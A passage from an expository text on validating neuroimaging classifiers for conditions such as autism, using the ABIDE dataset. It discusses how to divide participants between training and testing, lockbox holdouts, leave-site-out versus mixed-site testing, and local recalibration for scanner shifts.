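Recruiting an independent cohort is expensive, and every person a team reserves for testing is one it can't use for training. Gallitto and colleagues propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of participants between the two. The team retrains its model as participants arrive, for example after every ten. It stops when more training data would hardly improve the model, or when only enough participants remain for a conclusive test. It then deposits the model and tests it on the remaining participants. The researchers tried the rule on four datasets with more than 3,000 people in total. Weak classifiers, like those for autism and depression, need the largest test groups.

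Rosenblatt and colleagues mention an easier option called a lockbox, which is a part of the existing data that a team sets aside for one final evaluation. Because ABIDE is public, readers have to trust that nobody used that data before the final evaluation.

Leave-site-out testing may be too strict. Baygin and colleagues argue that the held-out unit must match the intended use, so mixed-site testing is the right design for a tool that will be used only at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Even a new hospital could adjust the tool before using it. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 70%, patients' and controls' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the new scanner raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. Sensitivity rises to 85% and specificity falls to 51%. Raising the threshold by the same amount would restore both to 70%. The hospital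 could estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations by scanning 25 local controls.

Such shifts probably occur, since Abraham and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity varied more across unseen ABIDE sites than chance would predict. But local adjustment helped little when Ubaida and colleagues tried it on ABIDE, or when researchers applied it to a depression classifier at a new Japanese site. Local controls can also mislead if they differ from the training controls in age or recruitment.

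A team that expects hospitals to calibrate its model can test how well the model works after calibration. It would fix the calibration procedure in advance, calibrate the model on some people at each held-out site, and score it on the others with and without calibration. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report any such updating and the performance after it. In ABIDE, only the larger sites have enough people for this test. Carnegie Mellon, for example, has 11 people in the usual sample, which is too few even for the calibration.
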